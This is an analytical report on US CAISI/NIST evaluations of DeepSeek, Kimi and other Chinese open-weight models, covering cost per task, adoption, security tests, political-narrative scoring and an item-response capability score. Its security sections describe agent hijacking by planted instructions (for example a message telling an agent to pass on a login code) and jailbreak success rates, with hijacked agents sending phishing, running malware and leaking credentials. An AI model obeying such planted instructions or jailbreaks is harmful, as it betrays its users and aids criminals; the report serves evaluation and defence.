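The comparison is not quite even, because gpt-oss is a much smaller model than V3.1. The larger of its two versions has about 120 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for V3.1. An organisation with a single powerful graphics processor could run gpt-oss but would struggle to run V3.1 at all. A fuller comparison of open models would also have included Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, and Hartford complains that both are missing. He overstates this when he says that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, since gpt-oss is one.

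The scores support a narrower claim than Lutnick's. The best closed American models were well ahead of DeepSeek at hacking, moderately ahead at programming and slightly ahead at most other things, while DeepSeek beat the open American model at nearly everything except hacking. NIST's key findings in September did not separate open from closed models in this way, but by December NIST was making the distinction, writing that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had improved on "the previous open-weight model frontier".

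### How a cheaper model came to cost more

CAISI's cost finding concerns the price of using the models. It leaves DeepSeek's claim about cheap training untouched.

According to NIST, one American reference model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 "to perform at a similar level" on the 13 performance benchmarks. The result surprised people because open models have a reputation for being very cheap. The investor Tunguz (2025) analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and describes open-source models as 10 to 100 times cheaper than proprietary ones.

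Both claims can be true, because the price per token differs from the cost of finishing a task. The cost of one attempt is the number of tokens the model reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price. An agent repairing software may call the model dozens of times and reread the earlier steps each time, and failed attempts also cost money. The cost per solved task is therefore the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

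Suppose model A costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 40 of 100 tasks. The total cost is $10, or $0.25 per solved task. Model B costs $0.12 per attempt and solves 60, so its total is $12, or $0.20 per solved task. Model B costs 20% less per solved task even though each attempt costs 20% more.

CAISI dealt with this by choosing two models that performed similarly. If both solve about the same number of tasks, comparing their total costs comes close to comparing their cost per solved task. Ticong reports that GPT-5 mini matched or beat V3.1 and was about 35% cheaper once retries, tool calls and completed work were counted.

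Public prices give a rough idea of how many more tokens V3.1 must have used. The price tracker Price Per Token lists V3.1 Terminus, a slightly later version, at 48% less than GPT-5 mini, assuming three input tokens for every output token. If a set of tasks cost $65 with GPT-5 mini and $100 with V3.1, the $100 would buy as many V3.1 tokens as $192 would buy GPT-5 mini tokens. At these prices, V3.1 would have needed roughly three times as many tokens (192 ÷ 65) to do the same work.

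That is only an illustration, since CAISI may have used different prices, and an open-weight model has no single correct price. Price Per Token lists five hosts for V3.1 Terminus, charging from $0.21 to $0.30 per million input tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* argues that a host can reach practically any price per token by changing how it serves the model, for example by making users wait longer or by limiting how much text the model can process at once.

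The same point weakens the report's complaint about speed and context length. Ticong reports that V3.1 took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond, against 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, and could hold only 64,000 tokens of context. He says these limits led to extra passes and used up much of DeepSeek's price advantage. But response time depends mostly on the hardware and the host, and the host can also set the context limit below what the model supports. Someone running the weights on better equipment could get different results.

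### Why GPT-5 mini, and what another choice would show

CAISI used GPT-5 mini to match models by performance rather than size, as iHLS, an Israeli technology news site, points out. Daily Security Review adds that the report explains this choice and acknowledges the limits of the comparison. The reasoning is sound for a buyer who would be satisfied with V3.1's results and wants them at the lowest price. Few such buyers would need a comparison with the most expensive American model.

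The result depends heavily on this choice, though. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was five times that of GPT-5 mini. If GPT-5 had used as many tokens as GPT-5 mini, the $65 bill in the example would have risen to $325, more than three times V3.1's $100. GPT-5's better scores would not have made up the difference, since even on Cybench, its best result, it solved only 84% more tasks than V3.1. Comparing the two companies' flagships would have shown DeepSeek's to be much cheaper and less capable.

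The open American model, gpt-oss, would probably have been cheaper than V3.1 because it is much smaller, but it scored lower on six of the eight published benchmarks and so did not perform at a similar level overall. It did better than V3.1 on the two cyber tests, where it would have been a reasonable reference for comparing open models.

NIST's heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", generalises from a comparison of one model on each side, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1. The cost figure is an average, so V3.1 may have been cheaper on some benchmarks. Press reports lost more of the detail. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models in general cost around 35% less to operate. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if GPT-5 mini costs 35% less, V3.1 costs 54% more (100 divided by 65 is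 1.54).

Hartford wrongly says that CAISI accused DeepSeek's models of costing more per token and that it gave no method. His praise of local use suggests a stronger point, that CAISI's 35% doesn't describe the costs of an organisation that runs V3.1 on its own machines. Such an organisation pays for hardware, electricity and staff, whatever any host charges per token. Its cost per task may be well below a commercial price if the machines are busy all day, or far above it if they are mostly idle.

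The figure could not last long either. A 35% cut in DeepSeek's prices would have eliminated the difference, and Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek released a new model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report. When NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek.

### What downloads can show

NIST found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in adoption, but that adoption of Chinese models had "greatly increased". Both can be true because the first finding is about the level of adoption and the second is about growth. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000%, but this figure doesn't show the total number of downloads.

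CAISI also counted queries on OpenRouter. V3.1 received 97.5 million within four weeks of its release, about 25% more than the American open-weight reference model received in its first month, according to Ticong. That puts the American model, presumably gpt-oss, at around 78 million. CAISI also counted modified versions, which developers make by training an open model further and publishing the result. By some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the major American providers combined, Daily Security Review reports.

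CAISI's December figures from Hugging Face support the opposite conclusion. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. This means that R1, which had caused alarm in January, had at most about half as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss.

V3.1 was ahead of gpt-oss in queries on one service, while gpt-oss was ahead of R1 in downloads on another. Model size probably explains some of this. Few people own machines that can run V3.1, so most of its users go through a host, which may have downloaded the weights only once. gpt-oss comes in a version small enough for a good laptop, which encourages people to download and try it.

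A download count is therefore a poor measure of use. A hospital that downloads a model and serves it to thousands of staff counts once, and so does a student who tries it for an afternoon and deletes it. Automated systems can also fetch the same files repeatedly. Counts of modified versions are unreliable too, since many versions may have no users besides their makers. A model's nationality can also be unclear. Some of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 were built on Meta's Llama, and others on Alibaba's Qwen.

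Query counts come closer to measuring actual use, but they leave out people who run a model themselves, use DeepSeek's app or buy directly from a developer. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who like to switch between models, so they may be quicker than a bank or a ministry to try a new Chinese release. OpenRouter's *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic, acknowledges that systematic evidence about how people use these models remains limited.

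Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models were "spreading fast" and compared them to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the United States has tried to keep out of its allies' networks. Hartford objected that CAISI counted local downloads while warning of national security risks, even though local copies send no data to China. He is right about the data, but hijacking can also harm the owner of a local copy.

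Tunguz reports that open models' share of all use on OpenRouter rose briefly to 35% in mid-2025, during the rapid growth of Chinese models, and then returned to its usual 22–25%. DeepSeek accounted for nearly 80% of open-model use on the service early in 2025, but its share had dropped by the end of the year.

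## September 2025: what the US report found about security and censorship

For its September 2025 report, CAISI tested how DeepSeek's models respond to attacks and to questions about Chinese politics. According to NIST's summary of the results, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

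The ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, so the table below lists some that Ticong and Daily Security Review took from the full report, alongside NIST's.

| Test | What CAISI counted | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Attempts to leak two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Agent hijacking | Phishing emails written | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) |
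| Jailbreaks | Malicious requests answered | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| CCP narratives, in English | Misleading narratives repeated | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| CCP narratives, in Chinese | Misleading narratives repeated | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

### Agent hijacking

NIST describes agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, as an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent may read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The attacker hopes the agent will follow the instructions as if they came from its user.

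CAISI used the AgentDojo framework for the test, according to Tom's Hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich developed it, and CAISI had already used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST describes four simulated settings, each with simulated tools for the agent to use: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The evaluators give the agent an ordinary task, plant a hostile instruction in the data it will encounter, and check whether the agent follows it. For example, an agent might have to summarise a week's messages, one of which contains an instruction to pass on a login code.

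Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulations sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and leaked login credentials. The hijacking rates measure what an agent would try to do, but the damage in real use would also depend on what its owner allows it to do.

The figure of 12 is an average over attacks with very different results. R1 tried to leak two-factor codes 37% of the time, against 4% for the American models, a ratio of about nine. Phishing has no ratio because the leading American model never complied. A twelvefold gap could also mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company might tolerate the first but not the second. Even at a 4% rate, 1,000 code-stealing messages would lead to about 40 attempted leaks, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. A company using an American model would therefore still need other protections, such as a person who approves outgoing mail.

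V3.1, the newest DeepSeek model in the evaluation, did better than R1-0528 on most of the capability tests, but NIST named R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model. NIST used R1-0528 for the headline figure, which gave DeepSeek the most favourable comparison its models allowed.

The choice of American models made DeepSeek's security gap look larger. The twelvefold figure compares R1-0528 with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are both closed-weight, and leaves out the open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI did test gpt-oss, and reported that it was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. That wording suggests that the gap between the open models is much smaller than twelvefold, and that there may be none between gpt-oss and R1-0528. The headline figure therefore mixes the effects of country, openness and general ability. A company can use it to estimate how much safer GPT-5 would be than R1-0528, but not how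 much of the difference comes from DeepSeek being Chinese.

A real attacker can also rewrite a planted instruction until it works. The September 2025 success rates do not show how long any of the models would resist such an attacker. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 describes a later hijacking benchmark that imitates this process with an automated search for attacks suited to each model.

Hartford correctly stresses that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft by DeepSeek's weights. The Commerce Department had told CAISI to look for backdoors, but none of the three tests checks for them. A hijacked agent leaks data because an outsider has tricked it, whereas a backdoor is a weakness deliberately put into the model. The lack of a finding is therefore weak evidence that the weights have no backdoors.

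### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime, applied a well-known jailbreaking technique, and counted how often each model helped. R1-0528 helped with 94% of requests, and the American reference models with 8%. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. The 94% figure is just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so those ranges probably cover particular models or types of request.

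A jailbroken model may comply with a malicious request without providing useful information, so CAISI's 2026 tests also measure how much relevant detail a response contains. NIST's 2025 summary gives only the share of requests answered. Ticong describes DeepSeek's outputs as detailed, but the 94% figure could still overstate their practical help to a criminal.

Outside researchers had found the same weakness months earlier. In January 2025 a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, which blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 used basic techniques to make R1 help with phishing emails and malware, and that Enkrypt AI got harmful content in 45% of its tests.

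DeepSeek's models had failure rates of 45%, 94% and 100% in different tests, so the result depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security had also found that DeepSeek's resistance varied widely with the type of attack. A rate from one test means little on its own, so tests that give several models the same prompts, as Cisco's and CAISI's did, are more useful. DeepSeek did far worse than the American models in CAISI's test. R1 also did far worse than o1-preview in Cisco's test, but some American models were almost as weak as R1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%.

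Hartford attributes the weakness to DeepSeek spending less money on safety training, and complains that NIST did not test early American models such as GPT-3 from 2020. Testing GPT-3 would not help a company choosing a model in 2025, but it would help explain the gap, since American developers may have had longer to work on the problem. Cisco's figures give that explanation some support, because o1-preview blocked about three-quarters of the prompts, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, blocked only 14%.

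The explanation about money is plausible, but it doesn't make the model safer to use. It suggests that somebody else could fix the problem. Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. If that claim holds up, the weakness comes from how DeepSeek trained R1, and further training can largely remove it.

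The result for gpt-oss is more informative here than in the hijacking test. According to CAISI's report, DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests, unlike both the frontier and the open-weight American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight but resisted the technique much better than DeepSeek's models did, so openness alone can't explain the gap.

Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. He and CAISI could both be right, because a developer can train a model to resist a famous technique and still leave it open to a less familiar one. CAISI's test is a good guide to what someone could get by copying a known jailbreak from the internet, but less so to what a skilled attacker could get.

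The amount of safety training a developer does seems to explain these weaknesses better than its nationality does. The evaluation covered only one Chinese developer, so it doesn't show that nationality is the cause. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused most malicious cyber requests even under a public jailbreak.

### What the evaluators compared

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, but it could reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through a provider's service, which may include the provider's own filters (system-level safeguards). If CAISI left such filters on, as it did in its 2026 safeguard tests, the jailbreak test compared DeepSeek's models without filters to GPT-5 and Opus 4 with them.

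The filters could account for much of a low score. As a hypothetical example, if a closed model answers 40% of jailbroken requests and the provider's filter blocks 80% of those answers, only 8% of the requests produce an answer that reaches the user (0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08). An evaluator testing the service would record 8%, although the model itself answered 40%. The gap between 94% and 8% may therefore exaggerate the difference in training.

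The open American model, gpt-oss, also comes without a provider's filter, and its result suggests that training accounts for a good part of the gap. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, however, so readers can't tell from it how much the filters contributed.

A strong reply to this objection is that people who host DeepSeek's model themselves get exactly the bare weights that CAISI tested. CAISI's comparison is therefore fair for a company choosing between GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, which includes filters, and V3.1 on its own servers, which doesn't. The company could add a filter, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, which Hartford recommends, but it would have to set the filter up, run it and check how much it catches. CAISI could have helped such a company by also testing V3.1 with a common filter, but NIST's summary mentions no such test.

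The comparison matters much less for a criminal who downloads a model to write malware, because they will not install a filter and can strip out the refusals from gpt-oss as well as DeepSeek. The jailbreak figures matter most for a company that offers DeepSeek's model to the public, and for people who misuse that service but lack the skill to alter a model themselves.

Releasing the weights also makes the weakness harder to correct, because DeepSeek can't change copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI, by contrast, can add a new filter to its service for all customers at once. FAR.AI, a research group, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and found that a public jailbreak for the earlier V3.2 still worked without changes. In *Security Stress Test*, the group points out that unskilled people can reuse one such jailbreak for many harmful requests.

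Filters probably matter less in the hijacking test. A filter that looks for questions about biological weapons would not normally stop an agent from forwarding an email. But some providers may also screen for planted instructions, which would lower the American models' hijacking rates.

CAISI ran the censorship test on the bare weights, which probably made DeepSeek look less censored than it would through the company's own service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an academic audit of R1 through that service, records cases in which the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". People who run the weights elsewhere would not get that message. CAISI's test therefore covers what DeepSeek trained into the model but not any blocking the company adds to its service.

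### The test of Chinese government narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI built the test itself because no standard one existed, Tom's Hardware reports. NIST does not say in its summary who wrote the questions or the list of narratives.

The test may have grown out of earlier government work. In July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a US government memo about a similar project, in which the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's talking points. A State Department official said the results might be published. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its test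 had the same aim and used the same two languages. These similarities make a connection likely, but neither the article's account of the memo nor NIST's summary confirms one.

Who wrote the list matters because they had to decide which claims were CCP narratives and which of those were "inaccurate and misleading". This is easy when a model denies a well-documented event, but harder with a claim about Taiwan's legal status, where a government's own policy can affect what it considers misleading. Publishing the list would let others check these decisions, although developers could then train their models to avoid the listed claims.

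NIST explained the scoring in December 2025, when it published a later version of the test. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across all questions. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, the model scores 20% on that question. The December version had more questions and talking points, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from September.

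Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. He describes these as percentages of responses, but by NIST's later definition they would be percentages of talking points. Either way, V3.1's rate was about twice the American one in English and four to six times as high in Chinese, so NIST's average of "four times" doesn't describe either language well.

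The absolute rates are also low. iHLS writes that DeepSeek's answers consistently reflected CCP narratives in both languages, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 5% in English. A British company that uses V3.1 to answer customers in English would encounter these narratives much less often than a newspaper that uses it to summarise Chinese politics in Chinese.

A score above zero doesn't prove deliberate censorship, since the American models also scored 2–3%. Some of the talking points may be common in the text all developers train on, and the graders may sometimes see agreement where there is none. The gap of two or three points in English is small enough for such errors to matter, but they are much less likely to explain the gap in Chinese.

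The score also seems to miss refusals, one of the most obvious kinds of censorship. A model that refuses to discuss a subject repeats no talking points, so it would get a low score unless the list also counts refusals. In 2023 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on television that the former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that DeepSeek, when asked about this in Chinese or English, often replied that it was unable to answer. A reader would reasonably call that censorship, but it might not count under NIST's definition.

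### Other governments' narratives

NIST asked the American models the same questions about China. Its summary mentions no questions about any other government's narratives, including the American government's. Hartford rightly objects that NIST "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". The White House had asked CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, only about CCP talking points and censorship.

DeepSeek's models repeated Beijing's narratives more often than the American models did, and that would still be true if GPT-5 turned out to repeat Washington's. But the test looked for only one government's influence, so it can't show that DeepSeek's models are more politically biased in general.

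CAISI could run a broader test by asking every model about several governments' narratives, which could show whether models tend to favour the country where their developer is based. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington describes an audit by Policy Genome that looked for Kremlin narratives in six models from different countries, including China. The audit asked seven questions about the war in Ukraine, which is too few for precise rates, but CAISI could use the same design with its much larger question set.

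Hartford also argues that a model trained on Chinese data, by a company subject to Chinese censorship law, will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is not a security vulnerability. The second point is fair, since a slanted answer about history does not give anyone access to a computer system. NIST listed censorship separately from security, although it described both as possible risks to national security. A comparison of two DeepSeek models casts doubt on training data as the explanation for the slant.

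### Independent tests of DeepSeek's censorship

In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. They ran the same prompts on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, through Microsoft's Azure service. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or about 13%. Because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 tended to censor, this rate doesn't measure how often V3 censors ordinary questions. It does show that R1 was much more restrictive than V3. If Chinese training data were the main cause of R1's censorship, two such closely related models should have behaved more alike, so much of the censorship probably came from something DeepSeek did in turning V3 into R1.

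*R1dacted* divides the censored responses from V3, the less restrictive model, into two types. Only 48 were of the rarer type, and most of those were refusals to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, researchers asked R1 in Chinese, in February and March 2025, to comment on each of 646 politically sensitive topics as a social issue in China. They then asked about the same topics without mentioning China. Comparing the answers separates topics that R1 always avoids from those it avoids only when the question is about China. CAISI's comparison with American models has a similar purpose, but it can't show whether DeepSeek's models treat China differently from other countries.

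Other tests support CAISI's finding that the language of a question affects the answer. The project SpeechMap.ai asked R1-0528 and other Chinese models 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China, in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model sorted the answers into three categories, so any bias in that model affects the results. China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media, reports that the models leaned more strongly towards the state's position in Chinese than in the other languages.

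NIST ranked R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model in September, but in December called it the most censored PRC model that CAISI had tested. A company that chose it for its resistance to hijacking would also get more censorship, at least in Chinese.

The Estonian service found that DeepSeek's answers became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. DeepSeek described Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991 and the Bronze Night of 2007, a period of unrest in Tallinn, in fairly neutral terms. CEPA also reports that when Estonian testers asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, without being asked, that China had always supported peace and dialogue. An average over 190 questions can hide such differences. If most questions concern older events, a model may get a low score and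 still be unreliable on current affairs.

CAISI advised developers to consider adding controls to their applications against political slant as well as hijacking, according to Daily Security Review. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* suggests that controlling slant will be difficult, because developers who built on Chinese models in the agency's tests struggled to remove the official line. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon, but it can't supply a fact that the model has left out, and developers or readers would notice the omission only if they already knew the fact.

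## December 2025 to May 2026: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI followed its September report with evaluations of two more Chinese open-weight models. NIST published short summaries of the results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. For V4, CAISI combined each model's results into a single capability score and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. Other estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier range from three to ten months. Much of that variation comes from the choice of tests. Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks produce nearly all of the gap it found.

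### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement was modest on average, at 4.3 points across the eight benchmarks, but more than modest on some tests. K2 Thinking made no gain on Cybench, which uses hacking competition tasks, and gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. On the other cyber test, CVE-Bench, it solved 50.5% of tasks against V3.1's 36.7%. It also scored about seven points higher on each of the two mathematics competitions. On one of them, SMT 2025, it scored 93.1%, above every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5 (91.8%).

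K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all three agent benchmarks, by as much as 33.5 points on Cybench. But it led gpt-oss, the open-weight American model, on seven of the eight tests, including one cyber test. In September gpt-oss had led the best DeepSeek model on both cyber tests, so by December it was no longer clear that the best open-weight model for hacking was American.

CAISI also reran its test of Chinese government narratives with more questions, and in Spanish and Arabic as well as English and Chinese. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the narratives when asked in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These results can be compared across languages, because the same model answered the same test, but not with V3.1's 12% in September, because that test had fewer questions.

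NIST published no hijacking or jailbreak results for K2 Thinking, although those tests had produced the largest gaps in September.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not security or censorship. CAISI set up the model much as it later set up GLM-5.2, but checked the installation against only one of DeepSeek's published results, on GPQA-Diamond. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, except for PortBench, where it gives the percentage of hidden test cases the model's programs passed.

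| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rebuilding a program in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
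| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Capability score | All domains | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems. Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held out. CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, keeps the set CAISI used "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

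CAISI presented its results as a correction to DeepSeek's. It wrote that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it had not picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

DeepSeek's own claim was more modest than this contrast implies. Its technical report, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, puts V4 slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a trajectory that trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* remarked that developers rarely say such things at a launch. CAISI's summary doesn't mention the passage. So CAISI and DeepSeek disagree over whether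 the gap is eight months or three to six, not eight or two.

### How the capability score works

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses pupils' right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

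p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, then θ − δ = 0 and the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The formula gives odds of e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

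CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, at 1260, leads V4, at 800, by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4's odds are then 4 / 14 ≈ 0.28, which gives a chance of 0.28 / 1.28, or about 22%.

No row of the table shows a fourteenfold ratio. On the hacking challenges, where V4 did worst, the odds were about 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for V4, a ratio of five. A fourteenfold difference on each task can still produce ratios this small. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which GPT-5.5 solves 99.9%, 80% and 1% of the time. V4, with a fourteenth of the odds on each, would solve them 98.6%, 22% and 0.07% of the time. The averages are 60% and 40%, and the ratio of the odds at those averages is only a little over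 two. The models score almost the same on the very easy and very hard tasks, which brings their averages closer together.

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. If it had weighted every problem equally instead, SWE-bench Verified, with 489 problems, would have counted about sixteen times as much as OTIS-AIME, with 30.

CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. It describes each task only by its difficulty and each model by a single ability. If a model is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking, its score falls between the two and describes neither very well. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, yet its score is 199 points lower, which would give it about a third of Opus 4.6's odds of solving any task, including mathematics tasks.

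Another weakness of the statistics is that item response theory was developed for exams taken by many people, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and many tasks, and the models' abilities may cluster together. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these differences make the method less reliable. CAISI's 35 models are a very small sample by the standards of the original method. The scores can still be useful, and Keller and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper for NIST that explicit statistical models of this general kind give more accurate results than simple averaging. But the ± 28 beside V4's score doesn't account for the possibility that the statistical model is wrong.

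CAISI also does not explain how it converted PortBench's partial-credit scores into the pass-or-fail results that the formula needs.

### From 800 points to eight months

CAISI plotted the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates. V4's lag is the time between its release and that of the earlier American model with about the same score. That model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4.

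CAISI also drew a trend line for each country, using a procedure it explained in its July report on GLM-5.2. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and the trend is the straight line that best fits those models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. The American and Chinese lines were also about eight months apart. That agreement makes the estimate more credible, since a lag measured from a single pair of models could be an accident of when two companies launched them.

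American scores rose from about 800 in August 2025 to 999 for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and then to 1260 for GPT-5.5 in April. On these figures, the American frontier gained about 33 points a month up to Opus 4.6 and about 100 a month in the eleven weeks that followed. The average over the whole period was 54 points a month. At that average rate, V4's margin of 28 points either way equals about half a month of gains.

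When progress is uneven, a small difference in score can greatly change a lag measured in months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure published by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scores 151.6. The first American model in Epoch's table to score higher than K2.6 is Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, which puts K2.6 five months behind. If K2.6 had scored two points less, that model would have been GPT-5 and the lag more than eight months, because the leading American scores hardly moved between August and November. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so its data are consistent with either lag.

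The eight-month figure measures how much earlier American companies reached the level that DeepSeek reached in April. It does not predict how soon a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5, which could take more or less than eight months.

### Which tests produce the gap

Applying CAISI's weights to the percentages in the table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 83 and V4 a score of 63. The hacking challenges account for 7.8 points of this 20-point gap, ARC-AGI-2 for 6.6, PortBench for 3.4 and the other six benchmarks together for 2.2. CAISI's own calculation is different because it works with individual tasks and odds, and it also drew on older benchmarks.

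Those three benchmarks carry half of the total weight and produce about 90% of the gap. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are weighted so heavily because each is the only test listed in its domain. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts for as much as SWE-bench Verified and PortBench together, and three times as much as any mathematics competition. CAISI committed to its list in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing the results. Whether puzzles should count as heavily as all of software engineering is a separate question, and a bank choosing a coding assistant would probably weigh them very differently.

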